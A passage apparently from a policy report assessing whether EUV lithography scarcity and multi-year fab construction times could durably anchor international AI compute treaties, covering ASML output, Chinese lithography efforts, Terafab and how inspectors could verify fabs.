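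Forethought leans toward the reverse of Plan A, with a ban on new computing capacity and new fabs while software advances slowly. Governments could permit more hardware later, but would find it hard to destroy valuable data centers once they were built. Forethought admits that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that AI made more capable through better software may be harder to supervise than AI that runs on more chips.

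### Objections about cost and fairness

Some objections to physical limits would apply even if the limits lasted. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that governments could use control over hardware to invade privacy, expose trade secrets or entrench authoritarian rule. Some critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them instead to US rules for addictive medicines. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and nobody would need a license for a laptop. But Alexander concedes that if production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, governments might have to tax their chips or require designs that can't train AI. Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

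Other objections concern trade. A 2026 analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai criticizes US licensing rules under which a foreign buyer of more than 1,000 AI chips would probably need prior US government approval. The buyer would have to disclose sensitive commercial information, including the purpose of its data center, and would get little information in return. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission similarly argued that the 2023 US executive order on AI strengthened American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere.

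Bernabei and colleagues also report that developing countries fear being left behind, and that a United Nations advisory body called for shared access to computing. A freeze on new chips would make their position worse by preserving a distribution in which the United States has most of the world's capacity. Plan A would give other countries a share in return for joining. By 2040 the US share would fall from 80 to 35 percent, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent and the rest of the world's from 12 to 45 percent. Forethought counts China's gain as a drawback because it would put China in a stronger position if the agreement collapsed.

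### The disputed facts

People can disagree about fairness while accepting the same facts, but much of the dispute over durability is factual. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list how long a country would need to make its own AI chips or build a data center among the open research questions. The two camps disagree on these points:

- How much can money and political urgency shorten lead times?
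- Will EUV machines, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory stay scarce?
- How many of the existing chips would inspectors miss, and could a violator do enough with them before they wore out?
- How fast does the hardware needed for a given ability shrink, and do researchers need large clusters to keep reducing it?
- Which physical quantity, if any, will still track what AI can do several years later?
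- Can governments revise limits as fast as the technology changes?

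## Will EUV machines stay scarce and single-sourced?

EUV lithography machines, which only ASML sells, are the strongest candidate for a physical basis for AI rules. Each costs about $200 million, and fabs need them to make the most advanced AI chips at a normal cost. A rule tied to these machines would stay effective only while nobody else could build them and their supply limited global AI chip production. ASML's monopoly seems much more likely to last than the shortage.

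### How an EUV machine works

Lithography machines project a circuit's pattern from a mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. DUV immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers and EUV machines use 13.5, as Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, explain in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

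The machine has to make EUV light itself. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a laser fires at droplets of molten tin up to 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, an electrically charged gas, at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off EUV light, which almost every material absorbs, including air and the glass of ordinary lenses. The light therefore travels through a near-vacuum, and mirrors guide it to the mask and then to the wafer. Each mirror absorbs some of the light, which is one reason the source has to be so strong. The plasma also throws tin onto the mirrors, so engineers protect them with a flow of hydrogen.

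The mirrors are among the hardest parts to copy. The German company Zeiss takes months to make and align them. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis that probably fewer than 1,000 people work on EUV optics. ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes these parts, and the subsidiary works only for ASML. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources. The finished machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

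Developing the light source took years of trial and error, and ASML tried xenon before tin. An industry consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008 and a full prototype in 2010, but Samsung and TSMC did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. ASML could afford to wait that long partly because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it.

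### ASML's output and order book

A machine's numerical aperture, or NA, describes how wide a cone of light its mirrors can focus. A wider cone prints finer detail. Most EUV machines are low-NA, with an NA of 0.33, while newer High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*), and 44 of them were low-NA (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML planned about 65 low-NA machines for 2026, 30 percent more in 2027 and possibly another 30 percent in 2028.

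| Year | Low-NA machines | Wafers per hour, newest model | Printing capacity added (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 230 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | about 65 | 230 | 1.5 |
| 2027 | about 85 | 260 | 2.2 |
| 2028 | about 110 | 260 | 2.8 |

The last column multiplies the number of machines by their rated speed. It is only a rough guide, because ASML will not introduce the faster model until early 2027 and some of that year's machines will probably be older models. Output in 2028 could also exceed 110 machines, since ASML was looking at adding perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

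Jacob (2026) reports in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* that chipmakers wait more than a year for ASML to deliver an advanced machine after they order it. By September 2026, ASML had nearly sold out its low-NA machines through 2027, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. In October, ASML told investors that its planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

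Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML delayed accepting those orders so that some machines would be left for later customers. It also began requiring down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" a customer who cancels. Regulators with access to the order book would know about such expansions in advance.

ASML began building a second campus in the Netherlands in 2026 and expects to complete the first phase in 2029. A factory for the machines therefore takes about three years to build, before any chipmaker installs a machine in a fab. But ASML plans to raise output from 44 machines a year to 110 before that campus opens, partly by assembling them faster. That increase is hard to reconcile with Sastry and colleagues' view that the supply of computing power is highly inelastic.

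It is also unclear what limits ASML's output. Patel treats Zeiss as the tightest bottleneck because it had not expanded aggressively. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not the limiting factor. He had a reason to reassure investors, but he made the statement while admitting a shortfall that he had promised in April to avoid "by all possible means".

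The shortage could also end because demand falls. Some investors doubt that AI spending will earn an adequate return, and a Jefferies analyst told Khaleej Times that financing problems or a lack of power for data centers could hurt ASML. TSMC already said in July 2026 that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. The shortage that ASML reports through 2028 is therefore a poor basis for a rule meant to last ten years.

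### Why the number of machines understates growth

Chipmakers can also print more with the machines they already have. ASML's current low-NA model printed 195 wafers per hour when it began shipping in 2024, and customers can upgrade it to 230. Upgrading 100 of these machines would add as much capacity as buying about 15 new ones, and a regulator who counted only deliveries would miss that added capacity. An upgrade takes much less time than waiting for a new machine or building a fab. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines was about €400 million higher than it had forecast, largely because customers wanted more speed.

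ASML's roadmap includes a low-NA machine for 2030 or 2031 that prints at least 300 wafers an hour, and a later one that prints at least 400. The model before the current one prints 160 an hour. If a treaty capped the number of EUV machines but let chipmakers replace old ones with the latest model, printing capacity could more than double under the cap. A limit on total wafers printed per hour would prevent that increase, but inspectors would have to check the machines' settings and software as well as count them.

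High-NA machines also complicate the count, because the latest model prints fewer wafers an hour (175) than a low-NA machine but can replace two low-NA exposures with one. High-NA machines print features about 40 percent smaller in one exposure, but each costs around $400 million, and Intel needed 250 engineers and six months to assemble one. Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use High-NA in production from 2028, and TSMC from about 2030. These plans extend ASML's lead into the 2030s, because a competitor that matched today's low-NA machine would still be a generation behind.

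### From machines to gigawatts

How many machines does a large data center need? In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel argued that ASML would be the biggest constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030. Kandek (2026) gives the numbers behind this for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. They take about 55,000 wafers made with a 3 nm process, 6,000 made with a 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. (Names like 3 nm refer to generations of manufacturing processes, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so these wafers alone need 1.1 million exposures. Most of the rest is for memory:

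3 nm wafers (1.1 million) + 5 nm and DRAM wafers (0.9 million) = 2 million exposures

Patel's estimate assumes that a machine prints 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the year, which comes to roughly 590,000 exposures. At that rate, one gigawatt takes about 3.4 machines working for a year, which Kandek rounds to 3.5.

The weakest input is the machine speed, only about a third of ASML's rating of 230 wafers an hour. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints* explains the low figure partly by the many exposures each wafer needs, but the 2 million exposures already account for those. Machines do run below their rating, for example when a layer needs more light. If they averaged 150 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only about 1.7 machines. The estimate is therefore better used as an upper figure for the machines needed than as a precise one.

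Even with that cautious figure, existing machines can print a lot of AI chips. Kandek puts the number in use at about 300. If chipmakers used them only for AI chips, they could print enough in a year for about 86 gigawatts of data centers. Four months at that rate would supply 30 gigawatts, the top of Epoch AI's range for all US AI data centers in late 2027. In practice the machines also print other chips, and a shortage of packaging could delay the AI chips. But a ban on new EUV machines would leave this capacity in place, so it would slow the growth of AI computing without stopping it.

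Patel's projection also shows how quickly estimates of this scarcity go out of date. Patel assumed that ASML would make slightly more than 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. Seven months later, ASML was planning 110 low-NA machines for 2028 and looking for ways to make more.

### China's EUV prototypes

The US government pressed the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, and Chinese companies have never been able to buy one from ASML. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to Jacobs, who summarizes the report, the team finished it early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not produced working chips. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

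The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, and Huawei coordinated the institutes and companies involved. The team used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auctions. About 100 young engineers took components apart and rebuilt them on camera, earning bonuses when they succeeded. The mirrors from a research institute in Changchun were still less accurate than Zeiss's. Because the prototype was built from salvaged foreign parts, it is weak evidence of how many machines China could make if it had to supply every part itself.

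Specialists in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix use EUV machines, doubted that mass production was close. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China might manage a single demonstration but was unlikely to develop a machine for high-volume manufacturing within ten years. He noted that Nikon and Canon had failed at EUV despite their long dominance in lithography. A factory would also need suitable masks, protective films and photoresists, and engineers who can control particles and hydrogen inside the machine.

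Later news reports described Chinese work on EUV but no breakthrough. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components came from China. The source produced 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while the film that protects masks in ASML's machines already has to withstand a 380-watt source. Langdao hoped to sell its source within three to five years, but specialists interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubted that China would have a viable lithography machine within a decade. Ahn suggested that such announcements could be meant to persuade the United States and its allies to relax export controls. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

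In November another Chinese company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for a source of the same general type. The Russian report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) describes several departures from ASML's design, including solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide lasers and mirrors made of many small elements. EUVIC's founder said the prototype could already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists. Those are useful steps toward an industry, but the funding is only a small fraction of the price of one ASML machine.

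Photoresist could hold China back even if the machines worked. In 2025, Chinese suppliers met about 3 percent of domestic demand for one of the two main types of DUV photoresist and less than 1 percent for the other, more advanced type, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*. Japan, which makes 50 to 80 percent of the world's photoresist, requires exporters to get a license for each sale of the advanced types.

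### When China could make them at scale

AI Futures Project and The Substrate estimated when Chinese machines could support large-scale commercial production, using ASML's history in two ways. The first method starts from the date China began and adds the time the global industry took. The second finds the ASML machine most similar to China's best current effort and adds the time ASML needed to get from that machine to large-scale commercial production.

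| Large-scale commercial use | Counted from the start of China's effort | Counted from China's best machine |
|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machines capable of 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV machines capable of 5 nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

For EUV, the forecast treats the 2025 Shenzhen prototype as roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV 12 to 14 years after those machines, and the same interval would put China at that stage in 2037 to 2039.

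These are starting points for a forecast. Chinese engineers can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as xenon, and can learn from published research, recruited staff and stolen secrets. China's main chip investment fund has $48 billion for its latest phase, with lithography among its targets, and AI may speed up the research. But ASML's most important suppliers were already among the best in the world when EUV development began, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of universities and state projects. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines, which gives toolmakers less practice with real wafers.

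The ranges are less precise than they look because they are based on only one successful case. For a rule made in late 2026 to work for a decade, the monopoly would need to last until late 2036. The earliest EUV date in the table is 2037, so even a small error would matter. If China needed 10 years instead of 12 to 14, the monopoly would end a year too early. If China worked twice as fast as ASML, it would have EUV production in 2031 or 2032.

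Other estimates mostly support a long wait. The bank UBS considered a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel expected China to have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but ASML had such machines for 13 years before commercial production began. ASML's judgment deserves some caution, since Fouquet said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach the stage that the Shenzhen team reportedly reached that same year.

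### What DUV can do instead

In multi-patterning, engineers split a pattern into parts and expose the wafer several times, which lets a DUV machine print finer features than its wavelength normally allows. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used this technique on ASML's DUV machines to produce 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to a stockpile of these machines rather than to Chinese lithography.

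Multi-patterning adds work and increases the chance of defects. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7 nm chip can take up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The difference in machine hours is smaller than the difference in patterning steps because EUV fabs also print most layers with DUV. The institute also cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work. A government that wanted chips for a secret project might accept such a process, even though a company that had to compete on price would struggle with it.

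China already has several hundred DUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese companies bought nearly 90 advanced immersion machines in 2024 alone, and that these could process several million 7 nm wafers if each ran at its theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes a year. Actual output is far lower. China produces only 1 to 2 percent as much as the US-led chip industry, and most of Huawei's AI chips in 2025 came from wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. Yield, other equipment and memory limit Chinese production more than the number of DUV machines does.

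Foreign governments can still restrict this route because China depends on ASML for maintenance. Its DUV machines need specialized servicing about every six months, often by ASML on site. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban sales and servicing. dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft ASML auf 'Outperform'* (2026) reports an analyst's estimate from late November 2026 that a complete ban on exports of immersion machines to China would put 16 percent of ASML's revenue at risk.

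China has begun making its own immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the leading producer. Chinese manufacturers planned to ship about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 to SMIC and two other chipmakers, according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

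For China's machine makers, quality is a bigger problem than quantity. Tom's Hardware compares the most advanced Chinese DUV machine, made by Yuliangsheng, to an ASML design from 2008 for 32 nm processes. Reaching processes below 10 nm would take a redesigned machine and several more years. UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, but AI Futures Project forecasts that they won't be good enough for 7 nm chips until the mid-2030s.

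DUV machines therefore weaken a rule based only on EUV machines even before China builds an EUV machine of its own. To prevent advanced chipmaking, a treaty would also have to cover DUV immersion machines, their spare parts and their servicing.

### The disputed machine

In June 2026 a US claim circulated that one of ASML's EUV machines might have reached China, which ASML denied. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, described a rumor that had been ridiculed, and argued that older equipment limits how far Chinese chipmakers can advance and that access to DUV is also tightening.

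A single diverted EUV machine would not give China much production. Patel estimates it could print enough chips for about 0.3 gigawatts of AI data centers a year if it ran normally, which would be difficult without ASML's engineers and spare parts. It would probably be more useful to the engineers trying to copy it. There are only a few hundred EUV machines, each is huge, and ASML knows which customer bought each one, so inspectors could settle such a claim by visiting them all, which they could never do for millions of AI chips.

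### What would settle whether this anchor lasts a decade

AI Futures Project advises observers to ignore one-off announcements and watch whether chipmakers use Chinese machines to produce real wafers. The Shenzhen project's own dates allow an early test. If its machines have made no working chips by 2030, the forecasts for the late 2030s will look sound or even optimistic. If SMIC is using several of them on commercial wafers by then, ASML's monopoly may not last until 2036. Chinese mirrors and photoresists good enough for regular production would be more informative than another light source.

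Three early-stage projects could change the forecast. The American company xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and supply it to ASML's machines, which could make them more productive while leaving ASML as their only supplier. Another American company, Substrate, is trying to build an X-ray lithography machine that would compete with ASML's. A group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing is also working on an accelerator-based light source.

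The number of EUV machines a rival would need to undermine a rule depends on the rule's purpose. If ASML meets its targets, by the end of 2028 it will have added about 260 low-NA machines to the 300 or so in use in early 2026. A Chinese company making 20 a year would need well over two decades to match that total, so China could remain behind in total AI computing long after it builds its first working machine. But a country that wanted only enough chips for a secret one-gigawatt data center would need no more than three or four EUV machines running for a year, along with enough memory and packaging. A treaty against building dangerous AI in secret could therefore lose the ability to rely on EUV scarcity once the first few Chinese machines work reliably.

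## How long does a leading-edge fab take to build and fill?

A lithography machine is useful only once it is installed in a working fab. TSMC estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build and one to two more to ramp up, for a total of three to five years, not counting permits.

### From permits to full output

A builder first needs land, water, power and permission. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts a modern fab's water use at around five million gallons a day. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The machines are so sensitive to vibration that builders avoid sites near highways and railways.

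In the United States, permits for larger fabs can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by the president's science advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* explains that the main obstacle in the past was the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit before construction starts. Federal subsidies can trigger a further environmental review.

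The builder then puts up the outer building, or shell, and fits out the clean room, where filters keep dust off the wafers. The shell makes up only 20 to 40 percent of a new fab's cost. SemiAnalysis expects construction of the first large fab at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas, to take 20 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026).

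Installing the machines, which the industry calls tools, can take nearly as long. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, describes fabs with 2,000 tools and a 40,000-square-meter clean room. Each tool has about 50 connections to supplies and other equipment, so installers have to make roughly 100,000 in total. SemiAnalysis expects this stage to take 17 months at Terafab.

During qualification, engineers run test wafers through the whole process and adjust it until the chips meet their specifications. They often start with simple memory circuits, whose faults are easy to locate. Early production for customers, called risk production, comes before volume production. TSMC plans risk production of A14, its next major process, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Engineers have less to work out when a fab copies a process already running elsewhere.

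In the ramp-up, the fab increases its wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process each month, while engineers raise the yield:

good chips = wafers started × chips per wafer × yield

Suppose a fab starts half its planned number of wafers, and 60 percent of its chips work, compared with a target of 80 percent. It makes 37.5 percent of the working chips it will make once it reaches both targets.

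In July 2026, TSMC's chairman, Wei, told investors on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. This figure includes developing the process, so it does not contradict his lower estimate for a fab alone. Wei had a commercial reason to stress long lead times. He told an analyst who asked about competitors in July that choosing a chipmaker is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", and he had given the lower estimate in April when an analyst asked about Terafab.

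### Differences between countries

VerWey calculated that, between 1990 and 2020, 635 new fabs took an average of 682 days, or just under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

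Long-run average build times in the fastest and slowest regions differ by only about six and a half months, less than the uncertainty in TSMC's estimate of the ramp-up. But those averages have changed over time. In the United States, the average build time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s, taking 675 days on average, down from 747 in the previous decade.

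The data cover many kinds of fabs, leave out time spent on permits and expansions of existing fabs, and stop when production begins. Foreign firms such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs in China, so China's build times don't show how fast Chinese chipmakers could build such fabs alone.

Inexperience explains part of the American slowdown. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, nobody had built fabs on a large scale in the United States for more than 20 years, and few builders had the necessary experience. A fab builder quoted by Semiconductor Digest put the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. He said a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months to build, though that figure may not include permits and design.

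### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its Phoenix campus in 2020 and began volume production at the first fab there in late 2024, more than four years later.

| Arizona fab | Status in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | In operation | Since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | Building complete by January, tool installation under way in October | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
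| Third | Under construction by January | Planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | TSMC applying for permits in January | No date |
| Fifth | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date |

The dates in the table come from SemiWiki's text of TSMC's January call, Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

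TSMC's first Arizona fab started a year late. TrendForce reported that Intel's fab in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas had also fallen behind their original schedules. But TSMC moved its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027, Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026. By October, TSMC chairman C.C. Wei was promising volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of that schedule, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

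Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that TSMC has cut its construction time abroad from about six quarters to four or five. The first Arizona fab took up to three years. The four-to-five-quarter figure probably covers only the building, since TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told investors in April that a new fab still takes two to three years. TSMC's experience with local suppliers and regulators shortened construction, but ramping up production depends on different skills.

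TSMC has not set firm dates for its newest fabs. When asked for a timetable for the extra $100 billion the company committed to Arizona in July 2026, Wei said the schedule depends on the market and on customers. If the fifth fab follows his general estimate, it will reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. If a treaty froze fab construction during those years, its drafters would have to decide whether work on half-finished fabs could continue.

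### Faster routes to more chips

A company can skip the slowest stages if it already has a building. TSMC's second Arizona fab was receiving tools in October 2026, nine to twelve months before its planned start of volume production. An empty shell therefore shortens a future expansion to about a year plus the ramp-up, provided the tools are available. A government preparing to leave an agreement could build shells before it leaves, because they contain no restricted equipment.

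TSMC also converts older production lines. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described converting 5 nm tools in Tainan, Taiwan, to make 3 nm chips and sharing capacity between the 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. TSMC planned to close two old fabs that use smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge products. Conversion reduces 5 nm capacity, so total output grows less than 3 nm output does. A rule that registered only 3 nm fabs would not cover those lines until after the conversion.

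Better yield adds chips without any construction, so satellite images would not show the increase. A working fab that raises its yield from 60 to 80 percent makes a third more good chips from the same number of wafers.

When these routes aren't enough, TSMC builds several fabs at once. According to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor* (2026), the company plans to build or expand nine a year, twice its earlier pace, and has five 2 nm fabs starting up. It spent $101 billion on new capacity and equipment in the three years to 2025 and budgeted $60–64 billion for 2026. In July it was building 13 fabs in Taiwan, including some for packaging.

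Planned production dates still change. In April, TSMC scheduled volume production at its new 3 nm fab in Tainan for the first half of 2027. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, gives the first half of 2028. Either the summary is wrong or the schedule slipped by a year in six months, even in Taiwan, where TSMC has the most experience.

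### Terafab as a test of money and urgency

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX to make and package processors and memory at one complex. Neither company has made chips before, but both have money and are in a hurry. Intel joined in April and will provide 14A, its most advanced planned process, so Terafab doesn't have to develop its own.

The project has two sites. Tesla broke ground on a research fab near Austin in April, and SpaceX chose Grimes County for the volume fab in August. Contractors at the Grimes County site were digging foundations by mid-September. SpaceX reportedly ordered equipment in April, four months before it announced the location, so suppliers' order books contained early evidence of the project.

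In October Musk told investors that Terafab aimed for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars" on the date, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. Those quarters fall 27 to 32 months after the equipment order. SemiAnalysis expects the volume fab to start operating in late 2029 and reach volume production by mid-2030, a little over four years after the order. That leaves only six months for the ramp-up. If Terafab, as a newcomer, needed the one to two years that TSMC describes, it would reach full output between late 2030 and late 2031.

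Musk's earliest target conflicts with the construction schedule. He wants a working test chip from the Austin site in May or June 2027, but the building may not be complete before July. SemiAnalysis expects another six months of installation before engineers can process wafers there. Musk's target for volume production is also hard to reconcile with Intel's plans, because Intel expects to make 14A chips in high volume only from the second half of 2028.

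Terafab's first EUV machine will reportedly arrive in mid-2027 and then sit idle until workers finish the research fab. Terafab apparently used its money to secure an early place in ASML's nearly sold-out order book, but spending has not sped up construction as much. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reports that Musk thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Faster delivery to Terafab may mean slower delivery to other customers. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, warned in May that such projects would strain equipment makers' capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says Elon Musk is 'very serious' about TeraFab chipmaking megaproject*.

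Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that by November Terafab's buyers were visiting Japan and asking some toolmakers to deliver within months. The first phase in Grimes County would cost $16.8 billion. Terafab had told suppliers it wanted to process a million wafers a month after 2032, 70 percent of them for memory, but had not named a memory technology partner. A role for TSMC remained unsettled because TSMC insists on running any fab it takes part in, and Musk wants his own companies to run Terafab.

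### What inspectors could check

An international rule could be based on whether a fab exists, which tools it contains or how many wafers it starts. It is easiest to establish whether a large fab exists. Samsung's site in Austin covers a square mile, and drone footage showed the foundations at Terafab within weeks of the announcement. But the outside of a building doesn't show which process runs inside, and a small pilot line could fit into an ordinary factory.

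Tools reveal more about what a fab can make. An EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a delivery is hard to hide from a government that controls the ports. Inspectors could check the installed machines against the seller's records, but they would need to repeat the check because owners can move tools.

Wafer starts come closest to measuring output, but they are the hardest to check from outside. Inspectors would need production records and regular access to the clean room, where companies guard their most valuable secrets. They would also need to know the yield and be able to distinguish AI chips from phone chips made on the same line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring fabs so that inspectors can locate AI chips from the moment of manufacture, and adds that interviews and whistleblower programs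 could help verify claims about chip production.

Companies already do some of this checking for business reasons. Wei told investors in July that TSMC looks at the progress, location and racks of its customers' AI data centers to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. An inspectorate could ask for the same information, though TSMC gets it as a supplier that its customers depend on.

### When two buildings are one fab

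Inspectors also need to know which buildings belong to the same fab. The Entity List, part of US export controls, names particular foreign companies and sites that need a license to receive American technology. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, describes two neighboring buildings of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. An automated overhead track, or wafer bridge, can carry wafers between them, so they work as one fab for production.

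Legally, the two buildings were separate. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced AI processors. The other officially ran only older processes, so it could import equipment that is useful for both older and advanced ones. If wafers cross the bridge between the buildings, the advanced line can use tools that its owner could not legally have installed in the same building. Patel and colleagues show that the connection exists and argue that it isn't credible that the buildings share nothing, but they don't document specific wafers crossing.

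The report describes similar arrangements elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, which was not on the list, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that was on it. Companies could also deliver tools to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. The report favors stricter controls, and its case against each neighboring company rests partly on inference. But a rule that depends on separate legal entities encourages such arrangements even if some of those inferences are wrong.

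Defining a fab by the name of its process has a similar weakness. The original US controls of 2022 covered the Chinese memory maker CXMT. New rules in 2023 changed how to calculate the relevant chip dimension, which put CXMT's process just outside the limit even though production hadn't changed. The company also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

A treaty would therefore need to define a fab by what its buildings can do together. It could treat all clean rooms that can exchange wafers as one fab, whoever owns them, and require a report whenever someone moves a controlled tool. Patel and colleagues go further and recommend that regulators treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. That would close more loopholes, but it would restrict equipment for ordinary chips in cars and appliances, which would make an agreement harder to accept.

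### What would settle the estimate of four to five years

Epoch AI's estimate for a new leading-edge fab seems reasonable for the United States. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production, and SemiAnalysis's forecast for Terafab is similar. For an experienced company building in Taiwan, three to four years may be more accurate. Neither project yet shows the full time needed to build and fill a fab, because TSMC has not published the date its first Arizona fab reached planned output, and the Terafab figure is a forecast.

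Better evidence would require the same dates for every project: the first binding equipment order, the main permit, the first tool installed, the first chips sold, and the month when the fab reached its planned wafer starts at a normal yield. Companies keep some of these dates secret, so a treaty would have to make them disclose the dates.

Terafab will be the clearest test of how far money can shorten the schedule. If it produces chips in volume by the end of 2028, a rich newcomer with a licensed process will have needed less than three years, and four to five years will be too long for a treaty to assume. If it is still installing tools in 2029, the estimate will have held despite an unusually determined effort to build faster. A few working test chips from Austin in 2027 would not settle the question, because they would not show high yield or large output.

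## How long do packaging and memory shortages last?

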